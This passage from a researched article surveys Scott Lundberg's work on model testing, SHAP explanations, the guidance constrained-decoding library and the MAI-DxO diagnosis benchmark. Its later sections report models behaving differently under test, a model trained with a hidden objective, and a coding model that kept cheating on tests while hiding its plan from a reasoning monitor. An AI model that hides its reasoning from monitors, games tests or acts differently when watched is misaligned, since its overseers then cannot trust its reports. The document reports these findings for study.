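*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which Lundberg and Ribeiro co-authored, applied the idea to images. The user describes a kind of picture in words, and the tool retrieves matching ones from a public collection of billions. Language models have since taken over more of the testing. Developers routinely have them write scenarios, play the user and grade the answers, while people check some of the results.

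### Patches, tools and GPT-4

Retraining is a clumsy way to correct one misunderstanding. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, a paper that Lundberg and Ribeiro co-wrote, let a developer write the correction as a sentence: "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Each patch has a condition c and a consequence q, and the corrected output for a text x is

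g(x, c) × I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] × f(x)

Here f is the original model, g is the estimated probability that the condition holds, and I is a prediction that takes the consequence into account. If the text is about a bomb in a restaurant, g should be near zero, so the original answer stands. The team trained g and I on made-up examples with nonsense words whose meaning changed each time, so that the model had to use the patch to answer correctly.

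For restaurant reviews where the food and service differed in quality, patches that told the model which one to judge by raised its agreement with the instruction from 54% to 80%. On ordinary benchmarks, one to seven patches did as well as retraining on up to 100 labelled examples. Simply adding the patch to the input worked badly with T5, the model used in the tests, which often changed answers it should have left alone. Current models follow such instructions far better, and a developer would now usually just write the sentence into the prompt.

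Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues (2023) built ART, which lets a language model use a search engine and run code without further training. Given a new task, ART finds similar ones in a small library of worked examples and shows them to the model, which writes a solution as a series of steps. When the model names a tool in a step, ART pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. For a physics problem, the model might search for a formula and then run a short program to do the calculation.

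ART beat ordinary prompting with examples by 10.8 percentage points on average across unseen tasks. When people corrected some of its worked steps or added tools, it beat the best published results for GPT-3 by more than 20 points on 12 tasks. Developers now train models to call tools directly, and agents that do so for hours are common, so ART is mainly of historical interest. ART interrupts a model partway through its output, much as guidance does.

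In March 2023 Lundberg, Nori and Ribeiro also published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4* with 11 co-authors. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, is now several generations old. A paper with so many authors is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks about general intelligence.

### Explanations for a purpose

Lundberg explains his views most clearly in the 2021 interview with Podcast.\_\_init\_\_. He argued that every explanation needs an alternative for comparison, and gave the example of two people applying for a car loan. Bob scores 520 and is turned down, while Sue scores 600 and gets the loan. Lundberg said that if Sue were the only person who had ever existed, explaining her score would make no sense.

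The choice of alternative is less obvious for pictures and text than for a loan form, where it can be Bob's answers or the average applicant's. To measure how much half of a photograph matters, someone has to replace that half, and using black, a blur or a plausible invented background changes what is being measured. Lundberg therefore made this choice a separate component of shap, so that users could see and change it.

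Lundberg said he learned at a week-long hackathon that a good comparison can still answer the wrong question. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ran the hackathon, which was about how lenders should explain rejections. It was almost certainly the October 2020 event, with more than 75 participants, described in the CFPB's *Tech Sprint on Electronic Disclosures of Adverse Action Notices*. US law generally entitles rejected applicants to know why they were rejected. Lundberg noticed that people want those reasons for different purposes. Some want to catch a mistake or identity theft in their records. The public has an interest in knowing if a lender relies on something like taste in music. Many applicants just want a better score next time.

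For the first two purposes, the applicant needs the most informative feature. For the last, they need the one that would help most if they changed it. In an additive model like InterpretML's, the difference is easy to write down:

- Informative: hᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of hᵢ over all applicants, which is the SHAP value.
- Actionable: the slope of hᵢ at xᵢ.

A short credit history might put someone's credit score 40 points below average, though another year of history would add only two points. Their card balance lowers the score by 10 points, and they could regain all 10 by paying it off this month. SHAP would correctly rank credit history first, but that ranking would be of little use to them. Lundberg added that slopes are a fair guide only if the features are equally easy to change.

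He thought lenders should give "action codes" alongside the existing reason codes, though he said that was for others to decide. Many teams at the hackathon had similar ideas, and the CFPB describes one proposed simulator that would show applicants which changes would most easily get them approved.

This is the closest Lundberg comes to a position on regulation. He also recorded an interview for a series on credit by FinRegLab, a research organisation, but the summary in FinRegLab's *Podcasts & Webinars* mentions only explanation techniques. He has made no known public statement on catastrophic AI risk or on AI regulation more broadly.

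### Causes in the model and causes in the world

An applicant who pays off a card changes their score, because the model sets the score. Most models only predict outcomes that happen for other reasons, so changing an input the model relies on may not change the outcome. Lundberg and four Microsoft colleagues, including Dillon and LaRiviere, demonstrated this with an invented subscription business in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They generated 10,000 customers from rules they had written, so they knew what caused people to renew. They then trained a tree ensemble to predict renewals and explained it with SHAP.

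According to the SHAP charts, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and those with bigger discounts were less likely to. Both patterns were real and useful for forecasting revenue. But reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, encountering one made renewal less likely, and discounts made it slightly more likely. The patterns came from a hidden factor, how much customers needed the product. Those who needed it used it more, reported more bugs and renewed anyway, while the sales staff gave discounts to the ones they expected to lose.

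Spending on advertising also looked effective and had no effect at all. In this case the data contained the real causes, which were how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. A method called double machine learning can deal with that. It predicts both the spending T and the renewals Y from the other features W, and then checks whether what is left over in one goes with what is left over in the other:

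Y − E[Y | W] = θ × (T − E[T | W]) + noise

Here E[Y | W] is the renewal rate predicted from W, and θ is the estimated effect of spending. The method correctly found no evidence of an effect. For discounts, it estimated a large negative effect when the true one was small and positive, because no column in the data recorded how much people needed the product. Dillon and colleagues conclude that estimating the effect in such cases requires an experiment or some other source of randomness.

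Lundberg said on Podcast.\_\_init\_\_ that SHAP runs a kind of randomised trial on the model's inputs. The trial can establish what makes the model's output change, but a manager deciding whether to spend more on advertising needs a different trial.

### Looking inside large models

When he studied very large models, Lundberg also preferred to change the input and watch the output, which tests the whole system and needs fewer assumptions. Some explanation methods instead trace an output back through a neural network layer by layer. In his experience, these methods got worse as networks got deeper, and on a 50-layer image network the result was scrambled by the time it reached the pixels. He thought it was easy to look inside a big model and find pieces that seem to behave as expected.

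He acknowledged that this approach has its own problems. Nobody can try every combination of pixels, so shap cuts an image in half, tests each half and divides the one that matters more. A pixel or word may also mean little by itself. He thought that methods for finding concepts inside a network could supply better terms for an explanation.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made studying the inside of a model more useful than Lundberg expected. Researchers can now break a language model's internal activity into a very large number of recurring patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as predicted. This applies Lundberg's own approach of changing something and watching the result to the model's internal activity. It partly addresses his worry about pieces that only seem to behave as expected,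 though the resulting accounts are still incomplete.

Watching a model's behaviour has meanwhile become a less reliable way to test it. Advanced models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use and may act differently, which the classifiers that AdaTest tested could not do. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because the training data also helped, the exercise does not show how much access to the internals helped.

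### Training against an explanation

His warning that training a model on its explanations rewards it for lying was partly a warning about his own work. In his H2O.ai talk, Lundberg had suggested controlling a model by penalising its explanations, which he said was sometimes much easier than penalising its internal parameters. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on doing this with neural networks. The training then minimises

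prediction error + λ × penalty(explanation)

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. A developer who wants a model to ignore a sensitive feature might penalise any credit that the explanation gives it.

At the time of the interview he still thought the technique was valuable, but he had come to see the danger in it. He said models don't have the emotions that lead people to lie, but they are very good at following incentives. A model that gives up a useful feature to lower the penalty loses accuracy, but it can lower the penalty without that loss by hiding the feature's use from the explanation.

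OpenAI researchers reported a close parallel in 2025. They had a second model read the written reasoning of a model that was learning to program, and penalised the first model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on the tests. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plan. Written reasoning differs from a feature attribution, but the incentive is the one Lundberg described. But other experiments that year, which used lie detectors in training, produced either honesty or evasion, depending on how accurate the detector was and how far the training let the model drift from its starting point.

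## The guidance library, and work at Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI

Lundberg's other main project at Microsoft Research was guidance, an open-source library for controlling what a language model writes. Such control is useful when a program needs an answer in a specific format. For example, if a program uses a model to find how many tablets a patient takes each day and stores the answer in a database column that holds numbers, "about four" causes an error, even though a person could use that answer. The developer can tell the model to answer only in digits, and current models usually do. But a model normally picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the instruction makes the wrong format unlikely but still possible. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a thousand would cause a thousand errors daily.

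### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding rules the wrong format out. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before choosing one, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. Suppose only digits are allowed:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
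|---|---|---|---|
| about | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| four | 0.1 | No | 0 |

In general, the new probability of a token t is

p′(t) = m(t) × p(t) / Σ m(u) × p(u)

where p is the model's probability, m is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Here the sum is 0.4, so 0.3 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. The software picks a token, adds it to the output, works out which tokens may come next and repeats the process.

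Most programs need output more complex than a number. Many use JSON, a text format that puts labelled values inside braces, with a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. In an article on vLLM, a popular program for running language models, Red Hat (2025) points out that what can validly follow an opening brace changes as the model writes each field. The software therefore has to track its place in the schema and compute a new mask for every token.

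Masking guarantees only the form of the answer. The model in the table can no longer write "about", but it can still write 4 when the patient takes 2.

### Programs that share the writing with a model

Guidance also lets a developer mix ordinary code with generation. To fill in a record with a name and an age, the program writes the opening brace and the label "name", and the model writes the name and stops at the closing quotation mark. The program then writes the label "age", and the model writes digits. The code can use what the model has written, for example by adding a field for a guardian if the age is below 18.

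This prevents errors and also saves time. A model generates text one token at a time but can process supplied text in a single pass, so it is faster for the program to write the braces and labels than for the model to generate them.

Handing text back and forth can cause errors when the program stops at an unnatural place for the model to start. Suppose a prompt ends in "http:". In many vocabularies "://" is a single token, so web addresses in the model's training data nearly always appear as "http" followed by "://". A separate ":" token after "http" is therefore evidence that the next characters are not "//", and the model may write a space or something else that breaks the address.

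Lundberg's remedy was token healing. The software removes the last token of the prompt, here the colon, and has the model continue from "http" with a token that must begin with a colon, so the model can now choose "://". Guidance does this automatically, according to a guide to the library by Nous Research, an AI company. Without it, a developer could get worse output because of a stray colon or a space at the end of a prompt, and would be unlikely to guess why.

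### From templates to llguidance

Researchers had published forms of constrained decoding since at least 2019. The Guidance developers say their library, which Microsoft released in 2023, first made the technique popular. Lundberg worked on the library with Ribeiro, Nori and others.

The first version of guidance was a template language in which developers wrote out the whole text and put commands in double curly braces wherever the model was to fill something in. Short templates were easy to read, but loops and conditions needed special commands, so developers had to learn a second programming language to write anything complicated. In late 2023 the developers of guidance replaced the templates with plain Python. A program now adds text and generation calls to a model object in sequence. One call makes the model choose from a list such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and another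 makes it match a pattern, such as a date written as year, month and day.

The library stayed at Microsoft, where Microsoft Research's *guidance* (2024) presents it as a project for controlling model output. The largest later change was a new engine for computing the masks, llguidance, written by the Microsoft researcher Michał Moskal. Guidance adopted it in version 0.2.0, released on 7 January 2025. The engine arranges the vocabulary as a tree of shared beginnings, so it can reject every token with a given beginning at once. According to Moskal (2026), in *llguidance 1.7.0*, it needs roughly 0.05 milliseconds of processor time per token with a vocabulary of 128,000. A small language model on a fast chip takes about 15 milliseconds to produce a token, so the constraint adds well under 1% to that time.

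Because llguidance is separate from the Python library, other projects can use it without adopting guidance. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, added llguidance in February 2025, and vLLM offers it as one of its engines. Moskal was still the listed author of llguidance in March 2026. It is less clear who now leads maintenance of guidance itself.

Masking needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually keep control of that step. For their models, only the company can guarantee the output's format. Lundberg says on his website that one such company, OpenAI, uses guidance for its structured JSON output. OpenAI launched that feature in August 2024 (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). The llguidance developers date OpenAI's adoption of their engine to 20 May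 2025, in project notes reproduced in IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description*. Lundberg's claim is therefore broadly right, but the feature had existed for nine months by then, and OpenAI adopted Moskal's engine, not the library that Lundberg had written.

### How well it works

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison. The team collected nearly 10,000 real JSON schemas, mostly from public code on GitHub, and tested guidance against three other open-source tools: Outlines, XGrammar and the constraint feature built into llama.cpp. Moskal and Nori, who helped build guidance, also co-wrote the paper. The team released the schemas, so developers of the other tools can check the results.

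Guidance was the only one of the three tools tested on llama.cpp that generated tokens faster than the same model running without constraints. Across five collections of schemas, the unconstrained model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token, guidance took 6 to 9, and Outlines and llama.cpp's own feature took between 27 and 47. Guidance is faster because it skips the model wherever the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a required label. However, it takes about 0.15 to 0.35 seconds longer to start, so on these figures it saves time overall only once an output reaches somewhere between 16 and 50 tokens. In a separate test against XGrammar, guidance again took less time per token and slightly longer to start.

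To measure coverage, Geng and colleagues gave each schema to a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and checked whether the output was valid. The table shows the percentage of schemas that led to valid output.

| Schemas | No constraint | guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| GitHub, easy | 65 | 86 | 75 | 59 | 79 |
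| GitHub, medium | 38 | 69 | 57 | 29 | 52 |
| GitHub, hard | 13 | 41 | 39 | 3 | 28 |
| Washington Post | 40 | 86 | 94 | 22 | 64 |
| JSON Schema Store | 21 | 30 | 38 | 9 | 33 |

Guidance led on six of the eight collections tested, including two that the table leaves out, and llama.cpp led on the other two. Outlines often did worse than using no constraint, mainly because it ran past the 40-second limit. A stronger model would do better without constraints, so the first column overstates what a developer gains today.

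Even guidance failed on most of the hard schemas. JSON Schema has dozens of features, and every tool supports only some of them. The tools differ in what they do with a schema they can't handle. Geng and colleagues also ran JSON Schema's official test suite, which has 45 categories. Guidance rejected at least one schema in 25 categories but let invalid output through in only one. XGrammar rejected schemas in three categories and let invalid output through in 38. Rejection is better for a developer who wants a guarantee, because it happens before any bad data reaches the program.

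OpenAI's own service was even more restrictive when the team tested it, some months before the reported switch to llguidance. It accepted 30% of the easy GitHub schemas and 9% of the hard ones, but nearly all the output it produced for those schemas was valid.

### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Masking can change the content of an answer as well as its form. In the tablet example, suppose the model would always have followed "about" with 2. Across all wordings, the probability of 2 would then be 0.6 and that of 4 would be 0.4. But because the mask is based only on the next token, it discards "about" along with everything that would have followed, and the software writes 4 three times out of four.

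Geng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the format forbids commas, so it may miscount the zeros and write "890000". A 2024 study by Zhi Rui Tam and others reported that format restrictions lowered performance on reasoning tasks. Will Kurt, whose company develops Outlines, replied that the drop came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas.

To test this, Geng and colleagues ran Kurt's prompts for three of the disputed tasks on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks were joining the last letter of each name in a list, tracking objects as people swap them, and solving school arithmetic problems. The model had to write its reasoning in one field and its answer in another.

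| Task | No constraint | guidance | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 50.7% | 54.0% | 51.2% |
| Swapped objects | 52.6% | 55.9% | 52.7% |
| Arithmetic | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.7% |

No tool lowered accuracy on any task, and guidance raised it by more than three points on each. The researchers think token healing may explain guidance's lead, but they did not test its effect separately. The unconstrained model may also have lost points for correct answers written in a form the scoring did not accept, which would account for some of the gain.

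The schema matters here as much as the masking. Because the reasoning field comes first and accepts free text, the model can write "about 2, so 2" before it reaches the field that accepts only a number. A schema that required the number first would bring back the problem in the tablet example. The results are good evidence that constraints need not make answers worse when a developer leaves room for reasoning. But they come from one small model and three tasks, and they don't show that a badly designed format is safe.

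### Google DeepMind

Lundberg was still publishing from Microsoft in March 2023. He later moved to Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, where he says he worked on the coding and reasoning abilities of Gemini, its family of language models. He is not on the contributor list for Google's first technical report on the models, *Gemini* (December 2023), but he is on the list for *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025), which narrows the dates only a little. The later list has thousands of names and gives no roles, so it confirms that he contributed but not what he did.

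The list also doesn't show that he was still at Google that July. It includes Marco Ribeiro, Mayank Daswani and Marc Wilson, who are joint first contributors with Lundberg to a Microsoft AI paper. That paper's team was already running its system in June 2025. Several people who had worked together on Gemini apparently moved to Microsoft AI before Google credited them.

### Diagnosis at Microsoft AI

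Lundberg returned to medicine seven years after Prescience with *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). He is one of its six equal first contributors, and Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is a co-author. Earlier evaluations of medical AI mostly gave a model the whole case and asked for a diagnosis, often from a list of options. But a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and each test costs money.

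The team built its benchmark from 304 consecutive teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A language model acting as gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A second model grades the diagnosis against a rubric that physicians wrote. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come mostly from the published list of a large US health system.

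The researchers then built MAI-DxO, a program that has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and a fifth checks for errors. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. Like the guidance library, MAI-DxO controls how a program uses a model without changing the model.

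For comparison, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases using the same gatekeeper. The models in the table are OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, both since superseded.

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
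| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cost-limited | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 56 | 83.9% | $5,084 |

Most of the accuracy gap between the physicians and the best system comes from o3. MAI-DxO with no budget raised o3's accuracy by about three points, which was not statistically significant, though combining several panels gave a significant gain. The clear benefit of MAI-DxO for o3 was lower cost. It improved accuracy more for weaker models, and by an average of 11 points across the models tested.

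One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests that cost $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisoning in the hospital from the first round and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

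The headline claim that the system was four times as accurate as doctors and 20% cheaper comes from comparing a cost-limited version on all 304 cases with physicians on 56. On the same 56 cases, the version with no budget was about four times as accurate as the physicians but cost 72% more. When it asked for one thing at a time, as the physicians did, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its cost fell to $3,991, still about a third more than theirs.

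The physicians also worked under unusual restrictions. All were generalists, who would ordinarily refer many of these patients to specialists. They could not use search engines, because the answers are online, and they had no colleagues or reference books to consult. The best of them got only 41% right. Nori and colleagues acknowledge all this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. The results show that o3 knew much more about rare diseases than a generalist working from memory, but not how it would compare with doctors who could make referrals and consult others as they normally do.

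The gatekeeper is another possible source of error. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged only eight, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. But the gatekeeper had the correct diagnosis when it invented test results, so those results may be more clear-cut than real ones. In a transcript printed with the paper, it invented the results of both the tissue biopsy and the bone X-rays, and they closely fitted the panel's leading theory. The physicians compared with the machine used the same gatekeeper, so clear-cut results would favour the machine only if it ordered more of the tests that settle a case.

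The most important limit for practice is the choice of cases. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. They also did not test physicians working with MAI-DxO, whereas Lundberg had tested anaesthesiologists working with Prescience. They say that the results do not establish clinical usefulness and that the next step is to validate the system in everyday practice.

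Microsoft AI has since turned to building its own large models. Its June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a reasoning model that uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The report presents the model as the first result of a process for continually improving models, and ranks it among the strongest of its size in science, mathematics and coding. The model was in public preview by 12 August 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. It is unclear whether Lundberg worked on it. His latest documented post is at Microsoft AI.
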